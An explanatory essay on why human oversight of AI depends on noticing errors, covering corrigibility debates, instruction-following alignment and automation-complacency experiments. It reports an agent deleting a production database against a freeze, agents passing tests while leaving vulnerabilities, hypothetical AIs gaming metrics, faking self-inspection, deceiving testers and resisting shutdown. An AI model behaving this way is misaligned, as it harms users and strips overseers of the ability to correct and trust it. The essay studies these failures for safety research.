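# How well people detect AI mistakes, and why correction by instruction depends on it

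## How a mistake gets corrected, and why someone must notice it first

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out, and much thinking about AI safety depends on it too. But someone has to notice that something has gone wrong before anyone can step in, and people often don't notice.

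An AI's principal is the person or body whose instructions it should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for the businesses that build products on a model and the users who talk to it. An instruction-following AI is one whose main goal is to do what its principal tells it, including stopping or changing course. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd (2024) expects developers to aim for this in the first AIs of roughly human ability. Correctability is the degree to which people can fix an AI's mistakes after it has made them.

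*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser on a person's behalf. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and one participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, but the cart held only two. Magentic-UI was easy to correct, since users could edit its plan, send it messages or take over the browser. One more instruction would probably have fixed the order, but the participant had read the log and believed it, and so had no reason to give one.

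### The chain of correction

To correct an AI's mistake, someone must notice it, find its cause and give a new instruction, which the AI then carries out. Researchers who study human error described much the same sequence long before AI agents existed. Jambon's 1998 scheme, which *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) summarises, has a diagnosis stage (detect the error, then explain it) and a recovery stage (plan the fix, then execute it).

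An AI's obedience secures only the last step of a correction. That is valuable if the alternative is an AI that resists, but the principal is responsible for every earlier step. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relays an account in which an overseer needs causal power over the system, epistemic access to what it is doing, self-control and fitting intentions. An obedient AI gives its principal causal power, but not necessarily any epistemic access. Even with access, the principal may not notice an error. According to Gaube and colleagues, the cues that reveal an error must be available to the overseer, who must then detect them and interpret them correctly. In the pizza case, the cue was available in the browser window while the participant read the log.

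Some researchers would reply that they want more than obedience. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with corrective interventions or, more broadly, helps to keep people informed and in control. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, go further and propose an AI whose overriding aim is to empower its principal to correct it. If asked for a cup of coffee, it would act in ways that are easy to see and undo, and it would volunteer its own flaws. In another example, the agent finds a refrigerator door open, shuts it and tells the principal. It does this because food that was meant to warm up can still be warmed later, while spoiled food can't be restored.

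An AI built like this would raise the odds that a mistake is noticed, because it would notice some mistakes itself. But it can only point out the errors it has detected. If an agent's own record wrongly shows three items in the cart, the agent will report three items, even if it is designed to be candid.

Someone must also notice a mistake in time to correct it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort 695 incidents and argue that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent completes between the points where that person is involved. In one of their cases, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The agent itself reported the deletion, but only after it was complete.

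### Counting the errors that remain

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on noticing. Let *e* be the error rate, the average number of errors per task. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of real errors that the checker notices, and *c* the chance that noticing an error leads to a successful fix. Of the *e* errors, the checker notices *e·d* and puts right *e·d·c*, which leaves

*e* − *e·d·c* = *e*(1 − *d·c*) uncorrected errors per task.

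If every error that someone notices is successfully fixed, then *c* = 1 and the errors that remain are *e*(1 − *d*). More obedience cannot reduce them any further.

If *d* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.9, the principal notices 40 of every 100 errors and corrects 36. Raising *c* to 1 would bring the number corrected to 40, while raising *d* to 0.5 instead would bring it to 45. Because the two factors multiply, a given increase corrects more errors when it is made to the lower one, which will usually be *d* in an AI designed to take correction.

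A detection rate of 0.4 is plausible. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people finished tasks and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. When participants saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, they recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong and 92% of the right answers as right. When they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65% of the wrong answers and all of the right ones. These numbers are rough because each display was shown with only two wrong answers and one right one, and the tasks differed between displays.

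*c* covers the AI's obedience, but also its ability to comply and the person's ability to find the cause and give the right instruction. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026), a paper on generating realistic errors in videos of step-by-step tasks, also separates noticing from correcting. Its model first determines whether a person notices an error and then whether that person acts on it, so an error can be noticed but never fixed. This also happened to users of Magentic-UI. Their hardest task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the twelve completed runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. For that error, *d* was 0.5 and *c* was zero, so all six mistakes went uncorrected. Two participants also noticed that the agent had assumed they lived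 outside Washington State. They asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them, which looks like incompetence rather than disobedience.

The formula is crude because it treats all errors alike, gives the checker one chance at each, and ignores fixes that break something else. It can still show what happens when an AI improves. The following numbers are illustrative, with *c* set to 1. An AI does 1,000 tasks and gets 5% of them wrong. Its principal notices 80% of the 50 errors, so 10 remain. A better AI gets only 1% wrong, but the principal, who now seldom finds an error, checks less carefully and notices only 40% of the 10 errors, so 6 remain. Errors have fallen by four fifths, but uncorrected errors have fallen by only two fifths. If the principal had still noticed 80%, only 2 would remain. Greater reliability therefore helps less than it seems to if detection falls as reliability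 rises. Psychologists have used flight simulators to test whether this happens.

Data from everyday use are harder to interpret. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 63% as involving some failure. Of those, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem, 12% were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed. When Potts and Sudhof gave newer models 2,000 of the old requests, the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

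Users may notice a bad answer and leave without complaining, so this figure is not a detection rate. Most of the conversations had only one user message, so there was no later turn in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The test of newer models used only single messages, so its finding about invisibility is weak. The data do support the conclusion that a company relying on complaints would hear about a small fraction of its model's failures.

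### Misses, false alarms and harm

A checker can miss a real error or raise a false alarm, which means judging correct work to be wrong. The detection rate is easy to inflate because it reflects only misses. A useless checker who rejects everything still has a perfect detection rate.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) suggests analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates two properties of the checker. Sensitivity is how well the checker can tell errors from correct work. Response bias is how readily the checker reports an error on given evidence. With the same sensitivity, a checker can miss fewer errors by requiring less evidence before reporting one, but will also raise more false alarms.

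People shift this standard according to prevalence, the share of checked items that contain an error. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, the kind of task baggage screeners and radiologists do. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not reliably change.

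The real shift may be smaller. It was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which rarely happens in ordinary checking. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. Finally, scanning an image for a shape is very different from reading code or legal advice from an AI.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports an experiment in which people searched displays for targets. When half the displays held a target, people found 58% of the targets and wrongly reported one in 2% of the empty displays. When only a tenth held a target, they found 40% and raised false alarms on 0.4%. Suppose that checkers of AI work behaved the same way, and that 100 of 1,000 outputs were wrong. With the stricter standard people applied when targets were rare, checkers would miss 60 errors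 and raise about 4 false alarms. With the looser standard, they would miss 42 and raise 18. The looser standard would be worthwhile if each false alarm took ten minutes to recheck. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, it would prevent about 2 misses and add about 16 false alarms.

Whether that is still worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed errors would do. The formula counts a missing portion of fries and a deleted database as one error each. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and by that standard oversight should keep down the expected harm from misses. If error *i* would do harm *hᵢ* when missed, and the checker notices it with probability *dᵢ*, that expected harm is Σ *hᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*).

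Weighting errors by cost can reverse the ranking of two checkers. Suppose nine errors cost $10 each and a tenth costs $10,000. A checker who catches only the nine $10 errors detects 90% of the errors but lets through $10,000 of damage, while one who catches only the $10,000 error detects 10% but lets through $90.

Medicine already takes a similar approach. *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy* studies a procedure that opens a patient's windpipe. It multiplies the probability of an error at each step by a score for how critical the error would be, and separately rates the chance of recovering from it.

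### How errors escape notice

*Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (2023), a survey of human-robot interaction, summarises Sellen's analysis of 600 everyday slips from a diary study. People caught some slips by perceiving the wrong action itself and others by perceiving its consequences. They also caught slips when an obstacle stopped them from going on, or when they simply remembered. They learned of others only because someone else noticed. A principal who hands a task to an agent and walks away can't see a wrong action as it happens, and has to rely mostly on consequences and obstacles.

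A silent error produces no alarm, failed test or other outward sign. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 cases in which an AI agent's repair of a security flaw passed the tests but left the flaw in place. Often the agent had renamed variables or added a length check but kept the dangerous call. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working agent system with 4,286 tests and 827 further checks, all of which kept passing during most of its silent failures. The best way to find these failures was for a person to look at the product as a user would. The comparison is partly circular, since the paper collects failures that the tests had missed. Even so, half an hour of this inspection each week kept finding more than the automated checks did.

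Other errors have visible effects, but only later. If an agent books museum tickets for the wrong day, the confirmation looks normal, and the visitor discovers the mistake on arriving at the museum.

A principal can also see the whole output and still miss an error because they lack the expertise to recognize it. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most over-represented in software development, which they attribute to users who can spot mistakes and are inclined to object.

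Finally, the AI's own report may hide the error, as the pizza log did, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Participants in the flowchart study who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display meant to make errors easier to spot and tested it on twelve people, who found errors faster. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, though, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent had been right.

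## The proposal to keep AI safe by instructing and correcting it

Seth Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposes that the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) should aim only to follow its principal's instructions. This is meant to avoid two problems with making an AI safe by giving it good values and letting it act on them: nobody knows how to specify human values precisely, and an AI with a flawed version of them might resist correction. Under the proposal, the principal would adjust course as errors appeared, and people could work out what they want from the far future as they went along.

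Herd calls the aim "do what I mean and check", and compares the AI to a good employee. The first time the boss asks for a report, the employee confirms which report it is, where the information will come from and when it will be ready. If asked to increase sales of one product, the employee won't do it in a way that hurts another, because the boss might not want that. If asked to open a European division, the employee brings the boss a plan before committing the budget.

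The AI doesn't have to follow instructions perfectly at first. If it roughly does what its principal wants, the principal can use it to find and fix its own flaws, and repeat the process as it gets smarter. This takes time, and Herd assumes that AI will take months or years to get from about human level to superintelligence. Herd accepts that the plan would be much less workable if the jump were sudden.

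Most of his steps need someone to notice something:

| Step in Herd's plan | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Tell the AI to be truthful | The AI has detected the error and reports it |
| Have it check before doing anything consequential | The AI recognizes that the action is consequential, and the principal spots what is wrong with the plan |
| Have it run internal reviews to predict consequences | The AI foresees the harm |
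| Ask how it would interpret various commands | The principal asks about the right commands and notices a bad answer |
| Study its internal workings | Researchers can recognize a flaw or a lie there |
| Ask how its alignment could go wrong | The AI foresees the problem, and the principal can judge the advice |
| Repeat all this as it gets smarter | The principal keeps up with the changes |

Having the AI detect some of the mistakes helps because it can review far more work than a person can. Herd concedes that the plan fails if the AI is fundamentally deceptive. Even if the AI is honest, its principal has to decide whether to believe it.

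A commenter on Herd's essay doubted that telling an AI to be truthful would help much on questions whose answers are hard to check, such as which politician to elect or whether a safety method will still work on a superintelligence. The AI could say what the person wants to hear, and nothing would soon prove it wrong. If it gave an unwelcome answer, the person could decide that AIs are unreliable on such questions or switch to a more agreeable product. Herd replied that he meant a few principals at the developer, who would be less foolish than the average customer. This is a fair answer to the worry about agreeable products, but even a wise principal has no quick way to check advice about an election.

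### Herd's revision

In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) now thinks the approach is harder than he once believed, but also more likely to be tried. Developers already train their models to follow instructions, and this approach would keep the developers in control. He still thinks it is probably easier than giving an AI good values, and he lists four problems with it.

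The first problem is that an AI trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction. If it has been told to fetch coffee, a new goal or a shutdown would prevent it from doing so. Developers could make the AI prioritize its next instruction, but it would then have a reason to avoid shutdown, because no instructions can come after that. Herd's tentative fix is a ranked list of standing orders: shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the latest one. He admits that this feels like a clumsy hack, but current models are fairly good at ranking several goals.

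The second problem is deciding who the principal is. An AI needs to recognize impostors, settle conflicts between members of a group and know what to do if its principal dies. It also has to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Training it to obey may make it more likely to obey strangers. The third problem is that powerful AIs might have many different principals, some of whom would give foolish or malicious instructions.

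The last problem is that developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems, and these goals can conflict with following instructions. An AI with a lasting memory could think about such a conflict, remember its conclusion, and so change its goals.

An AI that resists new instructions lowers *c*, the chance that noticing an error leads to a fix. Drifting goals would probably also lower the detection rate *d*, because they could change without any instruction or visible event. But the four problems don't include an obedient AI making an ordinary mistake that its principal overlooks. Herd's main protection against this is to have the AI predict the results of major requests before it acts. He says this would help in proportion to how well the AI predicts.

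### When trial and error breaks down

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that humanity probably survives if this loop works for AI, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. Two familiar cases are a sudden jump in ability, which leaves no time for a second try, and an AI that deceives its testers. Wentworth adds several that require neither. For example, rewarding work that looks good can hide problems instead of fixing them.

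In one of his examples, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The design works, so they share the plans online and the world gets clean power. But they never asked whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered that it could, but people only find this out after the plans have spread everywhere.

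The model in this story is obedient and answers truthfully, yet no later instruction can take back the plans. Herd's proposal does address this case, because his principal would have told the AI to predict the consequences of anything important. A standing order to report any way a design could kill large numbers of people would probably have been enough. The order would need careful wording, since almost any useful machine can hurt someone, and a principal who receives hundreds of warnings may stop reading them.

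The example also shows a drawback of making obedience an AI's only aim. Wentworth's model had no reason to mention the bomb because nobody asked, whereas an AI that cared about people would have had a reason to mention it anyway.

Suppose the AI does give a warning. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees his enemy run water through a pile of dung, then mix the result with coal and brimstone, in what looks like a strange ceremony. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets his enemy see the castle from afar. He doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and listening to the two AIs argue wouldn't help much, because he couldn't judge their arguments either. He could make some powder and test it, but he would have to follow a recipe he doesn't understand from an AI he has no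 reason to trust, and the powder might explode.

A very small test might settle the question, if the lord could be sure it was small. He could also ask which AI had been right about things he could check. Wentworth grants that an AI can tell people what to look for if they are already confident it is on their side. A good record on checkable questions is some reason to trust an AI on uncheckable ones, but an AI can be excellent at checkable questions and still be wrong about the others without being dishonest. People hiring a human expert face the same difficulty, since outsiders struggle to tell a field's good practitioners from its bad ones.

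Wentworth's historical example is leaded gasoline. A laboratory test would have confirmed that lead made engines run more smoothly. But a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the damage to people, and the widespread use of leaded gasoline was in effect that test.

Here the problem is the discovery delay, the time between an error and someone's noticing it. An AI could shorten the delay by predicting the harm, but its principal would have to act on a prediction that might take decades to confirm, while every driver could feel the benefit at once. A commenter on Wentworth's essay said that the inventors knew lead was harmful and sold it for profit. If so, some people noticed the error early, but that did not lead to a fix.

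### Goals that are hard to measure

In these three examples, everyone who knew the facts would agree that something had gone wrong. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a harder case. You can use trial and error to find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help him decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because you can't quickly find out whether you succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising reported life satisfaction and helping people live well.

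Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 60% of them, so the police chief sees 600 reports. The chief tells an AI to reduce burglary, and a year later the chief sees only 300 reports. The AI may have prevented half of the burglaries, leaving 500, of which residents still report 60%. Or it may have made reporting so tedious that residents report only 30% of the same 1,000. The chief sees 300 reports in both cases, and so has no reason to correct the AI with a new instruction.

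The chief could survey residents to find out what really happened. Christiano expects fixes like this to work for a while. But each better measure can become the next target, and he thinks the systems will eventually be too complex for people to keep correcting the measures by their own reasoning. Companies would then look profitable and citizens would feel safe while people gradually lost control of where society was heading. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

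This is a claim about what AI could do if researchers fail to make it pursue what people intend. Christiano's median expectation is that they will succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Wentworth relies heavily on the same argument but is far more pessimistic. He thinks trial and error will almost certainly fail to align AGI.

### Whether repeated correction can still work

A commenter objected that Wentworth had drawn a false dichotomy between futures where iterative design works and futures where it fails. The commenter argued that a method can fix some problems and hide others, and that outcomes may fall along a range, so a partly effective method could get humanity to the threshold of safety it has to reach. Wentworth replied that companies already fix the problems their customers and engineers can see, without help from safety researchers. More of these fixes would matter only if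 the world happened to be just short of the threshold, which he considers very unlikely.

The commenter is right that noticing comes in degrees. Wentworth's reply depends on how many flaws more testing would reveal, and Max Harms is more hopeful about that than Wentworth is. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) imagines Yunna, an AI equivalent to about a thousand fast, brilliant people working together. Yunna thinks in readable language. Specialists study her internal workings, and guards set traps to catch misbehavior. Her training has rewarded her for shutting down when told to and for reporting other copies of herself that suggest scheming. But the training examples contain mistakes, so her idea of accepting correction is slightly wrong. Harms asks whether a wise and cautious principal could correct the remaining error.

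Harms thinks trying this would be reckless and would probably fail, but he doesn't see why it must fail. Watchful people might notice a jump in Yunna's abilities and pause. Yunna would search her own mind for problems. Philosophers could examine her ideas about correctability after other systems had paraphrased them, which should make her less persuasive. Harms puts the chance of doom at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what to aim for. If these are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He calls this thinking out loud, and the three figures are guesses.

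Wentworth answered in the comments that training can reward Yunna for producing text that sounds like a search of her own mind, but can't directly reward the search itself, and that faking the search may be easier than doing it. Harms compared this to doubting that a student knows algebra however many tests the student passes, even though each new kind of test provides some evidence. Wentworth replied that people who rely on such indirect evidence are usually wrong about what they are measuring, and would often do better to ignore it.

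That advice seems too strong, because a principal who ignored all indirect evidence could learn almost nothing about an AI's motives, and tests do sometimes catch bad behavior. Wentworth argues more convincingly that a passed test is weak evidence if an AI with the flaw being tested for would also have passed.

In the discussion under *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd makes the more modest claim that an instructed AI is much more fault-tolerant than one with fixed values, because the AI can keep asking what an instruction meant and the principal can keep explaining. Joe Carlsmith argues similarly in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that safe instruction-following leaves more room for error, since it depends mainly on the AI rejecting options that would mean going rogue and doesn't require it to have exactly the right long-term goals.

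This argument is convincing as a comparison. If an AI with fixed values refuses correction, *c* is zero and noticing its errors achieves nothing. If an AI accepts correction, any error someone notices might be repaired. Poor detection makes this advantage smaller but does not reverse it, except in cases like the fusion generator, where good values would have prevented a harm that nobody thought to ask about.

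A bolder claim is that an AI that accepts correction imperfectly will come to accept it fully. Christiano and Harms have both described a "basin of attraction" around corrigibility, in which an almost corrigible AI would help its makers remove its remaining flaws. Herd's 2024 essay made a similar claim for instruction-following. Jeremy Gillen (2025) disputes the basin idea in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He expects developers to quickly fix the problems that testing can detect, after which they would find nothing more to fix.

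Gillen's analogy is a cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. They will soon find and fix leaks, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and the lake has no such storms. To prepare for one, the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. For an AI, the ocean is the situation after it has run large research projects, learned from them, helped to redesign itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. A person who behaves well out of habit might drop the habit after examining it for the first time, and Gillen thinks an AI could do something similar. It couldn't warn anyone beforehand, because it would be guessing about its future self much as the researchers are.

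A small calculation shows what running out of detectable problems would look like. Let *V* be the number of flaws that tests can reveal and *H* the number that they can't. If each round of testing reveals a share *d* of the remaining visible flaws, and the makers fix all of those, then after *n* rounds

*H* + *V*(1 − *d*)ⁿ flaws remain.

Suppose that *V* is 80, *H* is 20 and *d* is 0.5. The makers fix 40 flaws in the first round, then 20, 10 and 5. After four rounds they have removed three quarters of the flaws, but no test will reveal 20 of the 25 that remain. The makers find fewer new problems each round, which looks to them like success. In practice the result may be worse, because training a model on examples of a fault can remove the behavior without removing its cause, which turns a visible flaw into a hidden one.

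*H* isn't fixed. One commenter noted that shipbuilders can soak bolts in warm seawater for a month to produce ten years' worth of rust, then test their strength. Better tests of this kind would make hidden flaws visible, but only if someone has already thought of the kind of flaw to test for. Another commenter asked why an AI couldn't flag a problem as it began to appear. Gillen conceded that this could happen when the change is gradual, for example if the AI slowly came to think that it knew more than its overseer.

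Gillen concludes that this approach is nearly guaranteed to fail. He bases this on imagining possible flaws and judging how many are plausible, and he acknowledges that searching for flaws can exaggerate the risk. His argument has still shifted the views of his opponents, Harms and Herd. Harms now expects the cycle of noticing and fixing flaws to end well before an AI is reliably corrigible, unless researchers develop much better theory. Herd agrees that there isn't much of a basin, though he thinks a human-level AI that still believes itself aligned could be a real help.

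### Do serious errors show themselves?

An optimist might reply that people mostly miss small errors, because large ones are hard to overlook. If that were generally true, a low detection rate would matter much less. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes, 99 that would cost $100 each and one that would cost $100,000. If its principal has a 40% chance of noticing each one in time, the expected loss from misses is about $66,000. If the chance is 95% for the expensive mistake and 40% for the rest, the expected loss falls to about $11,000, even though the overall detection rate rises only to about 41%.

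The lord needed to notice the danger in time, before the gunpowder exploded. Noticing a disaster afterwards helps people prevent the next one, as long as enough survives to learn from it and the error can still be recalled. The fusion plans had already spread too far for that.

Harm exposes errors well when it comes quickly, falls on people who can complain and has an obvious cause. A ship that leaks on its first day meets all three conditions, as do many business failures. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that societies cope with badly run organizations this way: customers leave, voters turn against governments and rivals take over. In his exchange with Harms, Wentworth accepted that market pressure can work where a fair share of customers can recognize a problem. Customers can recognize a broken product more easily than bad advice about a question nobody can check.

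Severe harm can also be slow, or so widely spread that each person notices little. Wentworth points out that lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and that something similar but stronger could weaken a society over decades. Even if the final disaster were obvious, its causes would not be. This is his answer to the objection that anything capable of wiping out humanity would be obvious, since "dead bodies draw attention". He doesn't present the scenario as likely, but it shows that an error can damage the abilities people need to notice it.

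Harm can also stay hidden until conditions change, like a weakness in a hull that only a storm would expose. People then depend on smaller failures to learn of the problem. But Christiano points out that if developers are good at correcting small failures early, they may not see any medium-sized ones before a large one.

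## Flight-simulator experiments on monitoring reliable automation

People have little reason to watch a system that seldom fails. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on how this affects them. The 40 participants each spent four 30-minute sessions at a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. In the first experiment, they steered with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks. An automated routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions and fixed the ones it detected, and participants had to catch the ones it missed.

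*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 24 people. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved away from the middle. If the routine detected this, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. If the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers warned everyone that the routine wasn't completely reliable and told them to concentrate on steering and fuel.

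For some participants, the routine caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of the 16 or only nine. For the others, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes, but the alternating group did better in every block after that. On average, the alternating group detected 82% of the routine's failures, while the constant group detected 33%. The researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but still didn't catch up.

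In the second experiment, people had nothing to do except watch the gauges. They detected failures very well, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work to do.

In the 1993 experiment, reliability that never changed hurt detection, but within the constant group, people whose routine caught 14 malfunctions did about as well as people whose routine caught nine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), however, reviews similar experiments and concludes roughly that people watch a system less carefully the more reliable it is. A larger experiment might have found an effect of the level too, and even the better routine failed far more often than real cockpit equipment. The 1993 results therefore don't show whether people check less when a system improves from 95%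 to 99%.

They do suggest that fewer errors can go undetected when a system is less reliable. The table's figures depend on the assumption that the constant group detected 33% of failures at both levels of reliability.

| Routine | Failures left to the person in ten minutes | Share the person detected | Malfunctions nobody caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, better | 2 | 33% | 1.3 |
| Constant, worse | 7 | 33% | 4.7 |
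| Alternating | 4.5 on average | 82% | 0.8 |

The alternating routine failed more than twice as often as the better constant one, but the routine and the person together missed fewer malfunctions. Few designers would deliberately make a system less reliable, but they could return the task to the person from time to time. In a later experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who had monitored the gauges without automation for ten minutes detected more of the routine's failures once it came back on.

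### A single failure in half an hour

Even the better routine failed twice every ten minutes. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, in either the first or the last ten minutes. One group did all three flight tasks, another only watched the gauges, and a third did a much simpler watching task.

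Among people with three tasks, more detected the failure when it came early than when it came late. They also did worse than people who monitored the engines without automation. People who only watched the gauges did equally well early and late. But detection declined on the simple watching task, even though those participants had nothing else to do, so boredom alone may sometimes cause a decline.

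Each person could supply only one detection or one miss, so these results are coarser than those from 1993. But a single failure after a long quiet period is much closer to what a pilot or someone supervising a good AI faces.

### Why people stop looking

Psychologists had known since the 1940s that attention declines over time. Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines, had people watch a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face for two hours. They had to press a key when the pointer occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps as the session went on, and most of the increase came in the first half hour.

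This can't fully explain the 1993 results, because people who only had gauges to watch kept detecting failures. Competing tasks matter too. Steering needs constant correction and mistakes show up immediately, while a gauge under automatic control usually needs nothing. People therefore have good reason to look at the steering display, which leaves less time to watch the gauges.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than one should because it usually works. Parasuraman and colleagues took their explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and that routine use then reinforces this view. On this account, people have no reason to reconsider their view of an automated routine that behaves the same way for two hours. The researchers had used this idea to predict that the constant group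 would do worse and that the difference would grow with time, which counts in favor of the explanation, but they didn't measure what participants believed about the automated routine.

Automation bias, which is closely related, means following an automated system's output over other evidence, or missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning makes what psychologists call an error of commission. A participant who overlooked a drifting pointer while the green light was on made an error of omission.

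In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained why people end up with such unsuitable jobs. Designers regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. The remaining tasks include watching for rare faults, which people do badly, and taking over when a fault occurs. Operators who seldom run a plant by hand lose the skill to do it, yet faults tend to arise in unusual conditions that demand more skill than normal. A good control system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

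In the formula for uncorrected errors, *e*(1 − *d·c*), automation reduces the error rate *e*. But it can also lower *d*, because people look less, and *c*, because they become less able to fix what they find. Bainbridge also saw that when a computer makes better decisions than people do, an operator can't check them by working through the same reasoning in time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

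Later experiments partly support this. In 18 experiments that compared more and less automation of a task, more automation usually meant better performance as long as it worked. The average rank correlation was 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings agree. When the automation broke down and people had to take over, more automation was associated with worse performance (average correlation −0.34). Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and only five of those found the decline.

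The decline was much steeper, at −0.90, when the extra automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. AI agents also choose actions, so this result would be important if it held up, but it seems to be based on only two experiments.

### Experts, training and the law

Many of these experiments used students rather than trained professionals like those in airlines and hospitals. But Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that experts as well as novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals.

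Newer evidence suggests this may be too pessimistic. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, try to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. By the researchers' measure, 3.9% of the cadets showed automation bias, compared with 9.0% of a similar group from the general public.

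The West Point cadets may have done better because the academy teaches them about AI. But people who choose a military academy may differ from other people, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. The task also involved weighing advice rather than keeping watch, so the result has little bearing on whether a cadet would still be checking after an hour without errors.

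Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems let human overseers understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. After a postponement in July 2026, the Act's duties will apply to some high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to the rest from August 2, 2028. If the 2010 review is right about instructions, telling overseers about automation bias will do little to prevent it.

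### Whether checking less is a mistake

The word "complacency" implies that someone is at fault, but Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and Complacency* that a missed failure doesn't prove it. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and even if they divide it as well as possible, they will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often a person ought to look at a gauge, then show that the person looked less often.

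To see why the distinction matters, suppose that checking an AI's work costs $5 of someone's time and finds 80% of errors, and that each missed error costs $1,000. If the AI gets 1% of tasks wrong, a check prevents $8 of harm on average and is worth doing. If the AI improves and gets only 0.1% wrong, a check prevents 80 cents of harm on average and isn't worth doing. A sensible person would then stop checking, and the detection rate would fall from 80% to zero, but the average cost of checks and missed errors would also fall, from $7 per task to $1.

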